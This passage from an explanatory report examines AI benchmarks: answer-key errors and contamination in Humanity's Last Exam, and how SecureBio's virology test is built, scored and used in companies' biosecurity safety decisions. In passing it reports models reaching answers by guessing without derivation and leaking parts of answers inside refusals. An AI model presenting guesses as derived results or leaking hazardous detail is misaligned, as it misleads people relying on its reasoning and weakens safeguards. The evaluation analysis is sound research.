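If a model scores 90%, it must have given the answer key's wrong answer on at least a third of the faulty questions, even if it solved every sound one. The most worrying explanation is that it has seen the answer key. It might also have made the same mistakes as the question writers, perhaps by relying on the same misleading source. Or the error estimate could be too high, because the key was right on some answers the experts disputed. A score above the ceiling would be worth investigating, starting with which "wrong" answers the model reproduced.

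No published score has reached that level yet. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, scored 65% with search and other tools. That would correspond to about 76% on the questions with correct answer keys if 15% of the keys are wrong, or about 88% if 26% are wrong. The uncertainty about the keys is larger than the gap between most competing models.

If a model matches 65% of the official answers, at most 35% of them can be wrong, unless the model is reproducing errors. So the 43% figure for physics can't hold for the exam as a whole.

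### From 3% to 65%

The models tested at launch scored 8% or less on the full exam. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the summer of 2025, and scores had roughly doubled again by February 2026. The table lists some of the main steps.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% (text-only) | 53.1% |
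| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

A run without tools tests what the model knows and can work out by itself. With tools, the model can typically search the web, read pages and run code. An AI agent in 2026 can search for much longer than the models that the organisers used to weed out searchable questions. Running code also makes some laborious calculations easy.

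News reports often mix scores achieved with and without tools. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Deep Think's 48.4% as the highest score achieved by 12 February, which is true only of runs without tools. A week earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 53.1%, according to AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The model almost certainly used tools, since Zhai and colleagues measured it at 39.0% on the text-only questions.

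Tool use also matters when judging the forecast by Phan and colleagues that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which didn't mention tools. With tools, a model had passed 50% by the first week of February 2026 at the latest. Without tools, the best score was still just under 50% in mid-February, and Mythos Preview passed 50% in April. The forecast was very close for one made when the best multimodal model scored 8%. It was also bolder than it looked, because the organisers didn't yet know how many of their own questions were unanswerable.

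Since April 2026, the best scores with tools have hardly changed. Mythos Preview scored 64.7%, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% in June, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% in September. Vellum, an AI software company that reproduced Anthropic's September table, noted that only 1.4 points separated the three models in it. Scores without tools kept rising, so the advantage from tools shrank from 8 points to 4.

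One explanation is that the remaining questions are the hardest. The physics audit makes it more likely that, at least in part, the models are running out of sound questions to get right. In that case HLE is saturating at around 65% or 70%, much earlier than the score alone would suggest, and a flat line on the chart is weak evidence about whether models are still improving.

Developers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, listed nine tests from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The nine include a test called Agents' Last Exam but not HLE.

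### One model, five scores

A model's score depends on who runs the exam and how. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported 64.5% with tools in its June announcement, then 63.8% with tools and 57.8% without in a September table. Artificial Analysis reported 55.5% in August, and an earlier result was 53%.

Part of the difference comes from Anthropic's safeguards, which block potentially harmful requests to Fable 5 in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model refused 9% of HLE's questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with a fallback that passes blocked requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 8% of the tasks across its index went to the older model, mostly scientific questions, including some from HLE.

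The exam's organisers banned weapons topics and virology, so the filters evidently react to a good deal of ordinary science as well. A developer with looser filters would get a higher score from an equally capable model, and a score that includes fallback answers partly measures a different model.

The model that grades the answers can also differ. Anthropic graded Mythos Preview with its own Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the organisers' o3-mini. Because companies can make so many of these choices differently, a lead of two or three points between their scores means very little. Differences within one table, where one tester ran every model the same way, are more informative.

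### Have the models seen the answers?

HLE's public questions have been online since January 2025, and people discuss them on forums, in articles and in research papers.

A model with web access might find the answers online during the test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked the model from searching or opening sites known to discuss HLE, according to a summary of its system card. A second model read the transcripts of every run and flagged any in which Mythos Preview seemed to have found answers from such sources. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions are sensible, but a blocklist can only include sites that somebody has noticed, and outsiders can't repeat the check without the transcripts.

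Contaminated training data would affect runs without tools as well. Without published scores on the private questions, outsiders have no direct check on this.

The errors in the answer key offer another way to test for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the key would reproduce its mistakes. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, the seven models matched the original answers only 8% to 20% of the time. Some of those matches must be legitimate, because the team had changed only the wording of some questions. Ansari and colleagues give similar evidence for a newer model, Fable 5, whose physics scores before and after the removals imply that it matched only about 7 of the 86 faulty keys.

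So these models had not memorised the whole answer key. They may still have memorised some of it, and this check works less well on questions where the key is right, because nobody can tell from a correct answer whether it came from memory or knowledge. But the result makes contamination an unlikely explanation for most of the rise in scores since launch.

### Right answers without the reasoning

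Faulty answer keys make models look worse than they are, but marking only the final answer can have the opposite effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on HLE-Verified, looked for correct answers that models reached without the step a question is supposed to test. For instance, a model might guess a formula from a few cases, or recall a likely answer and check only that nothing in the question rules it out.

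They found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to ordinary mathematics problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to HLE questions. An AI judge classified the solutions. To calibrate it, specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and the judge matched their labels about 75% of the time. It missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

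Some of the shortcuts are clearly bad. One model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", before proposing an answer. But it can be hard to tell a shortcut from a clever method. In the paper's leading mathematical example, a model has to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tries the primes nearby until a set multiplies to the right number. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut. However, a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. A mathematician with a computer would reasonably do the same.

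Their experiment with instructions is more convincing. On a set of hard math problems, they told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it couldn't derive an answer. Its accuracy dropped from 50.6% to 37.3%, and it abstained on 27.3% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived dropped much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so over half of the lost points had come from shortcuts.

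Shortcuts can also affect rankings. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 beat Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 48.1% to 46.9%. When only derived answers counted, Kimi K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0%.

How a model reached its answer matters to anyone who takes the score as evidence of scientific reasoning, because researchers working on a real problem have no answer key they can use to distinguish a lucky guess from a result. It may not matter to someone who only needs a correct number.

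### What a high score leaves out

The rise from under 10% to over 60% is far too large for any of these problems to explain. Models have become much better at difficult academic questions with short answers, but Phan and colleagues did not present a high score as evidence of research ability.

It is harder to say whether models have passed human experts. Live Science reported that experts score around 90% in their own fields, but the organisers published no such baseline. The figure also doesn't fit with their own audit. If experts reject 15% of the official answers, they can't match 90% of them, except in fields where the answer key is more accurate than average. But no single person could do well on the entire exam, so a model that scores 60% already has a breadth of knowledge that no human has.

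Research is different from answering exam questions. Ansari and colleagues, who had concluded that leading models could answer nearly all well-posed physics questions, also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of a type that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. An exam question comes with the information needed to solve it and a guarantee that a solution exists, while a researcher often has to find out whether the question makes sense.

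The errors that remained after the physics audit were often not about difficult physics. One question, about the diagrams physicists use to calculate particle interactions, asked for the sum of three numbers. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. On the cleaned-up physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91% at least once in four attempts, but a single attempt was right only 79% of the time. The higher figure might be good enough for someone who can check the answers, but someone who can't has to rely on the lower one.

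To study this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 prompts that, unlike HLE's questions, people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the prompts into families of four similar tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, but on average they got all four tasks in a family right only 85.8% of the time. Small error rates compound, so a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tasks gets all four right only 89% of the time. Most of the wrong answers were on prompts with images, where more time to reason helped much less than it did on text.

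## How was the Virology Capabilities Test built, and how did models do against virologists?

Unlike HLE, VCT has a score for human specialists. SecureBio had virologists answer parts of the test, each in their own field, and the leading models of early 2025 beat most of them. How much readers can infer about the models from this result depends on how SecureBio chose the questions and marks the answers.

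### Why ask about failed experiments?

SecureBio chose troubleshooting because it brings out tacit knowledge. When an experiment fails, several explanations usually fit, and a researcher chooses between them by remembering similar failures. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account of the project described troubleshooting this way during a PhD, showing several colleagues pictures of cells and lab notebook pages and telling them which next steps seemed sensible. SecureBio designed VCT's questions to resemble that conversation.

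Other benchmarks test troubleshooting more artificially. ProtocolQA, part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, introduces an error into a published laboratory protocol and asks the model to find it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) object that someone in a lab could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what the test measures. They consider VCT much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP's questions struck them as closer to a science quiz.

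VCT can test only the tacit knowledge that people can put into words when a colleague asks. Physical skill, which Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, comes from doing the work, and no written question can test it.

Another possible objection is that only an expert could describe a failed experiment well enough to ask for help with it. SecureBio partly concedes this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems virologists expect people to fail to solve without experienced guidance.

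### From 500 drafts to 322 questions

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the American Society for Virology's 43rd annual meeting. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six. Some descriptions make them sound more senior. The Center for AI Safety called the question writers "PhD-level virologists" in its newsletter, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) describes the human baseline as that of "world-class experts". Someone with six years of research experience is a specialist, but is closer in seniority to a recent PhD than to the head of a laboratory.

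The contributors submitted over 500 questions based on problems in their own experiments. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio also gave questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed the ones they could answer. These steps eliminated more than a third of the questions.

SecureBio left general molecular and cellular biology out of VCT and later covered molecular biology in a separate test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. Mueller and Donoughe list both among SecureBio's non-public benchmarks.

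A typical VCT question describes an experiment and its result, often with an image, followed by four to ten statements about what went wrong or what to do next. The test-taker must pick out the correct ones. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Bryce Cai paraphrased a question that asks which factors the researcher should change and which are irrelevant. Cai said one limitation is that a model answers once and cannot ask for more information, as a colleague would.

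### How SecureBio marks an answer

VCT's questions come in three formats. A model can choose the single correct option, select every correct statement from a list, or write an answer that a grader marks against a rubric. SecureBio recommends the select-all format and used it to test the virologists. According to Ho and Berg, this format is the hardest for models.

There is no partial credit. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model whose weights anyone can download, gives the rule as

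$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat S_i=S_i\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$, and $\hat S_i$ is the set that the model selected. The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a question has six statements, A to F, and A, C and F are correct. A model that selects only A and C has judged five of the six statements correctly, but it scores zero. It also scores zero if it selects A, C, E and F. Guessing rarely works under this rule, because four statements allow 15 different selections (not counting an empty one) and ten statements allow 1,023. A random guess therefore succeeds about 7% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten.

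A refusal also counts as a wrong answer in Reflection AI's tests, so a low score can result from a model's safeguards as well as from a lack of knowledge. Some models also copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers. The marking program would have treated these as missing answers, so Reflection AI removed the sign before marking.

Two OpenAI documents of August 2025 give different human baselines for virology questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives the average expert accuracy on VCT as 22%. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio, on which the average human scored 40%. OpenAI does not explain the gap. Differences in the choice of questions and format probably account for it, so the two baselines are not interchangeable. I think an easier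 answer format is the most likely cause only if the underlying questions are similar.

### Who can see the questions

VCT's questions are not public. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body that AI developers set up to work on safety. TakeoverBench is a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities.

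Restricting access to VCT lowers the risk of contamination, since its questions don't circulate on forums as HLE's do. But it also keeps outsiders from auditing the answer key the way FutureHouse and others audited HLE's, so readers mostly have to trust SecureBio's reviewers.

### The virologists' score

SecureBio asked each virologist which areas they knew best and gave them questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, they had not written or reviewed any of the questions they received. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The virologists' average score was 22.1%.

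SecureBio also reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. To calculate a figure like this, one compares the model with each virologist separately, on that virologist's own questions. Here is an example with four invented virologists:

| Virologist | Questions | Virologist's score | Model's score on the same questions | Model ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 15 | 40% | 33% | No |
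| C | 25 | 12% | 48% | Yes |
| D | 20 | 20% | 45% | Yes |

The model beats three of the four virologists, so it outperforms 75% of them. Each virologist counts equally whatever the margin, even though virologist B beats the model by one question and virologist C loses to it by nine.

This is a fairer comparison than setting o3's 43.8% against the virologists' 22.1%, because o3's score covers all 322 questions and each virologist answered only a selection. However, if the group is small, each virologist can change the percentage a lot. The published figures for six models, from 53% to 94%, would all fit a group of 36 virologists, in which each person accounts for almost three percentage points, but they would also fit a group of 64.

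### The first results

| Model | Accuracy on VCT | Virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| o1 | | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | 67% |
| GPT-4o | | 53% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, 14 months before SecureBio published VCT, so the public had access to this ability for over a year before anyone reported measuring it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared only in the autumn of 2024. Older models had already passed the median by then, so the models' lead cannot be explained by this kind of reasoning.

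SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all of them expected large gains. All of them said they did not currently use language models in their work.

### Justen's comparison of 27 models

In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025), Lennart Justen ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times on each of eight biology benchmarks. The benchmarks were VCT's text-only questions, the biology questions from MMLU, WMDP and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), two tests about research papers, and two parts of LAB-Bench.

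The best score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 did about twice as well as the virologists. Models also matched or passed experts on several other tests, including the biology part of GPQA. Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference, but models with built-in extended reasoning usually did better when they reasoned more. VCT scores had not levelled off, but scores on three of the older tests had, well below 100%. Justen attributed those plateaus to saturation and errors in the answer keys.

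Running each test ten times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but the small number of questions still limits the precision of the score. With 101 text-only questions, a score of 44% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way as an estimate of how the model would do on similar virology questions. That margin is too small to explain a score twice as high as the experts'. Justen also used SecureBio's answer key and expert baseline, so the study confirms how models score on VCT but can't show whether the key is right.

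### Scores since then

Models have kept improving on VCT, though more slowly than on HLE.

| Reported | Model | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | All 322 | 43.8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Full test | 48.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | All 322 | 52.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Full test | 57.4% |
| November 2026 | Beam | 107 text-only, second version | 52% |
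| November 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 107 text-only, second version | 56.4% |

The two Claude scores come from *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every virologist who had taken the test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Beating them all is hard because a virologist who answers only a small set of questions may do unusually well by luck.

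SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3%. This margin reflects the variation in score between runs. Treating the 322 questions as a sample of all the troubleshooting problems SecureBio could have asked about widens the margin to more than five percentage points.

In July 2026 SecureBio released a second version with 279 questions, 107 of them text-only. Virologists averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions. Reflection AI ran 13 open models on this subset, and GLM-5.2 came first, one point ahead of Inkling 1T. GLM-5.2 led Reflection's own Beam by only about five questions, so the ranking at the top means little. But all three scored more than twice the experts' average, and anyone can download them. Meta's Code World Model, a less capable open model built for programming, was also roughly on par with the virologists, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

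Progress may have slowed recently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models across its biology benchmarks, with no clear jump.

### Why did the experts score so low?

An average of 22% is very low for specialists working in their own fields with internet access, and SecureBio had expected them to do better. It believes the score was low because each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and an individual virologist is worse at finding that consensus than one would think. A model has learned from papers, forums and patents by many specialists, so it may be closer to their collective view than any one of them is.

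Strict marking explains much of the low score. Suppose every question has six statements, and a virologist judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is

$$0.78^6\approx 0.23,$$

which is close to the virologists' average. A model that judges each statement correctly 87% of the time would score about 43%, close to o3's result. Real questions vary in length and the judgements aren't independent, so these figures are only rough. But they show how a nine-point difference on single statements can become a twofold difference in the final score. "Twice as good as virologists" is therefore a misleading way to describe o3's lead.

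Scores on SecureBio's other tests also suggest that experts score low partly because of the marking. Experts scored about 33% on MBCT, according to Zhang and colleagues, although it covers routine laboratory techniques rather than difficult areas of virology. MBCT uses the same select-all format. Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which counts how many statements must be added or removed to reach the correct set. Comparing models and virologists on that measure would give a better idea of how far apart they are.

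Errors in the answer key are a less likely explanation. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and Ho and Berg note that some questions are reaching the limits of expert consensus, but they consider an error rate of 50% implausibly high after so much review. Later scores support their view. Mythos Preview matched 57.4% of the official answers, and lucky matches are rare in this format, so at most about 43% of the answers can be wrong unless the model makes the same mistakes as the question writers. Even if 43% were wrong, the virologists would have scored only about 39% on the rest.

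Laboratories also use different methods, and the answer key rests on agreement among a few reviewers, so virologists can lose the point for preferring their own method even if it works well. VCT therefore partly measures agreement with SecureBio's contributors, which may favor a model that has learned the most common practice. Laboratory trials would be needed to show whether the model's advice would rescue an experiment more often than a virologist's.

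The conditions also put the virologists at a disadvantage because they could not ask colleagues for help, which SecureBio's virologist remembers doing when an experiment failed. The 22.1% is the score of a specialist working alone for at most half an hour, and a whole laboratory might do much better.

Strict marking and the ban on consulting colleagues explain the virologists' low score, but they don't fully explain why models did better, because the models faced the same marking and had no colleagues either. SecureBio's explanation for the models' lead is the most convincing, though the consensus it refers to is that of a small group.

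### Opposite filters

HLE excluded questions that the models could answer, which made their first scores low by design. SecureBio instead excluded VCT questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so the models' first VCT scores could be meaningfully compared with virologists' scores.

SecureBio's filter still affects the comparison. Suppose 150 of 500 draft questions are easy to answer with a search, and virologists and a model would each get 90% of those right. On the other 350, the virologists get 22% and the model gets 44%. Over all 500, the virologists would score 42% and the model 58%. Removing the 150 easy questions lowers both scores but increases the ratio of the model's score to the virologists' from 1.4 to 2.

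The difference in filters also helps explain why HLE scores rose so much faster. The best HLE score without tools more than doubled between August 2025 and April 2026, while the best VCT score rose by less than 14 points in the year after o3's result. VCT kept many questions that models could already answer, so its scores had less room to rise than HLE's, which started near zero.

VCT's filter lowers the scores of non-experts. Zhang and colleagues gave 60 VCT questions to people without a scientific background, who had up to 90 minutes per question and could search the web but not use AI. They scored 5.1%, not far above guessing, although they had at least three times as long as the virologists. SecureBio had used different people to filter the questions, so the result suggests that the filter found problems that are hard for non-experts in general. But the filter was meant to produce non-expert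 scores near zero, so comparing novices with AI on VCT exaggerates the gap there would be between them on an ordinary mix of laboratory problems.

The filter also relied on web search without AI, which is becoming less common. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the novices to avoid the AI summaries that Google now puts above its results.

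## How do AI companies use the virology test in their safety decisions?

AI developers have used virology questions mainly to argue that a model is safe enough to release. As long as a model did worse than virologists, its developer had some reason to think it couldn't give expert help to a novice. Models then overtook the virologists, and companies now rely more on exercises with human experts and on precautionary safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have all used VCT or a variant of it, but none has named a score that would by itself trigger a safeguard.

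### What a low score can rule out

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, lists its first group of biology tests as "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of safeguards, on which a higher number means stricter protection. A rule-out evaluation is a test that any dangerous model should do well on, so a model that does badly probably lacks the dangerous ability. A good result is much less informative, because a harmless model might do well too.

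Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Say a company starts with a 30% estimate that its new model could give a novice serious help towards a weapon. It expects 95% of such dangerous models to beat the virologists' average, but also 60% of harmless ones. If the model scores below the virologists, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{below})=\frac{0.3\times0.05}{0.3\times0.05+0.7\times0.4}\approx0.05,$$

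and if it scores above them,

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{above})=\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.6}\approx0.40.$$

A low score cuts the estimate from 30% to 5%, while a high score raises it only to 40%. Once nearly every new model beats the virologists, dangerous or not, a high score barely changes the estimate.

So a test can stop being useful for ruling out risk long before models approach a perfect score. The best VCT scores are still below 60%, which leaves plenty of room to compare models. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median virologist in February 2024, so by the time SecureBio published VCT, the test had lost most of its value for ruling out risk in leading models.

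A low score is also reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on HPCT, its test about high-risk pathogens. OpenAI switched off the biological content filter on its API while SecureBio ran the tests on GPT-5.5.

Another weakness of comparing models with experts is that a model can be worse than a virologist and still help a beginner. The novices Zhang and colleagues tested scored 5.1% on VCT questions without AI. A model that scored 15% would fall short of the virologists' 22% but would still correctly answer many questions that those novices got wrong. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't give expert-level help than that it can't help at all.

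### A score right at the baseline

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated May 2026, describes a rare recent case in which a model scored close to the expert baseline. Code World Model (CWM) got 23.8% on VCT's 101 text-only questions, and the virologists averaged 22.0%. The report gives a 95% margin of 6.2 points either way, for a plausible range of about 18% to 30%. Meta could not use this result to rule out that the model troubleshoots as well as a specialist.

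Meta still judged CWM to be within the "moderate" risk threshold of its safety policy, and released it for anyone to download. It argued that someone looking for help with virology would gain nothing by switching to CWM, because anyone could already download models that did better on the same questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, and two other open models scored slightly higher than CWM.

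This argument makes sense for a developer whose model is behind the best open one, but not for whoever releases the best open model, who has to show that the release is acceptable in its own right. It also depends on the earlier releases having been acceptable, since each one raises the level that later developers can use for comparison. Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, in which a user retrains the model to remove its safety training and make it more harmful. OpenAI had tested a version of gpt-oss that it retrained this way.

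### Company by company

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a level called "High" for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The published contents list of its GPT-5.5 system card includes a test of virology troubleshooting with images, several other laboratory tests, and outside evaluations by SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A related model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology test in its own system card except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI treated both models as High despite GPT-Rosalind-5.5's lower virology score.

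Anthropic's system cards report VCT under the name "multimodal virology". Anthropic has used the results in decisions about ASL-3 and ASL-4, and since 2026 in decisions about two newer thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. TakeoverBench lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 on a single-choice version of SecureBio's virology questions, as well as on LAB-Bench and WMDP. Its policy defines critical capability levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and sets alert thresholds that a model should reach earlier. The company publishes less detail than Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), noted that Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro withheld many results.

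xAI included VCT among the dual-use tests in its model card for Grok 4, which scored far above the virologists. However, xAI's main biological threshold concerns behaviour. It sets a limit on how often a model may answer harmful requests, and the company uses filters to stay under it. A higher VCT score would not breach that limit.

| Model | Virology questions | Score | Threshold and outcome | Main basis for the outcome |
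|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Single-choice version | 37.6% on VCT itself, in SecureBio's tests | First CBRN level, not reached | Several tests |
| Grok 4 (xAI, August 2025) | VCT | Far above virologists | Limit on harmful requests answered | Refusals and filters |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025) | VCT | 48% | ASL-4, not reached | Several tests and expert judgement |
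| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Full VCT | 57.4% | CB-1, likely crossed | Overall judgement |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | Full VCT, run by SecureBio | 52.0% | High | Company and outside tests |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | Multi-select troubleshooting | Below GPT-5.5 | High | Company tests |
| CWM (Meta, May 2026) | 101 text-only questions | 23.8% | "Moderate" | Comparison with other open models |

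The scores in the table are not all comparable, because the companies used different subsets and answer formats.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. The safeguards included stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons.

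Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of evidence on this risk. Two of them, the multimodal questions and some longer written tasks, are about virology. The others include LAB-Bench, questions on bioweapons knowledge, tests of creative and computational biology, and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Experts also probed the models by hand in two exercises, one aimed at the higher ASL-4 level.

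The remaining item was an uplift trial, which came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The groups were small, and a good written plan is far from a working weapon, but the trial did compare people who had the model's help with people who didn't.

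Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could provide the level of help that called for ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model could do so, but under its policy, being unable to rule it out was reason enough to apply the safeguards.

Anthropic cannot have based its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on the virology score alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already outperformed 75% of the virologists in SecureBio's tests, and the major AI companies received those results months before April 2025, but Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2. It also released Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 on the same day as Opus 4, after putting both models through the same kinds of tests.

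VCT probably removed one argument for leaving the safeguards unchanged. A developer might have claimed that Opus 4 knew the textbooks but lacked the practical knowledge to help when an experiment failed, and a score below the virologists' would have supported this. Without that argument, the decision depended more on the uplift trial and the experts' findings.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks, as its first High-capability model in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on the virology test in April without receiving that classification. Google DeepMind also took precautions in August 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold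 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### More dangerous subjects, similar results

HPCT has the same format as VCT, but its questions cover certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses that an expert panel identified as especially concerning for misuse. Meta's report lists VCT as a test of dual-use capabilities and HPCT as a test of high-risk ones.

Experts and models both score higher on HPCT than on VCT. The table combines Meta's results for four open models with SecureBio's for GPT-5.5, and includes the models' scores on MBCT, the molecular biology test. The open models took just the text-only part of VCT, while GPT-5.5 took all of it.

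| | VCT | HPCT | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22% | 31% | 33% |
| CWM | 23.8% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7% | 33.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 56.2% |

The five models rank in the same order on all three tests. Several of the gaps are within the margin of error, so the exact agreement is partly luck, but the tests seem to measure much the same ability. HPCT is useful for showing that this ability extends to more dangerous pathogens, but it doesn't give companies a new way to rule out risk, because GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models outperformed every expert who took the test.

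SecureBio also has a test called World Class Bio, with 96 open-ended questions on expert knowledge that very few people have. A grader marks each answer against a list of points it must or must not contain. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

Other tests require a model to carry out a task with software tools. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on a set of three such tasks but did not set a record on any of them. On a separate set about protein design, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. Some of its refusals contained part of the answer, so the number of refusals overstates how well the model withholds dangerous information.

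SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows the difference between ability and refusal more clearly. A version of the model without safeguards set a new high score on a task about evading DNA suppliers' checks, while the version that OpenAI planned to launch refused the task outright. The high score is a reason to worry about the model's ability, so anyone judging the launch version would have to ask how well its safeguards hold up.

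The three SecureBio biologists who questioned GPT-5.5 found that it usually discussed dangerous topics conceptually and held back practical details. They thought this would limit its value to novices, but that it might still help an experienced person with planning and research direction. VCT scores can't measure that difference, because the questions are the same no matter who might use the answers.

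### Safeguards by default

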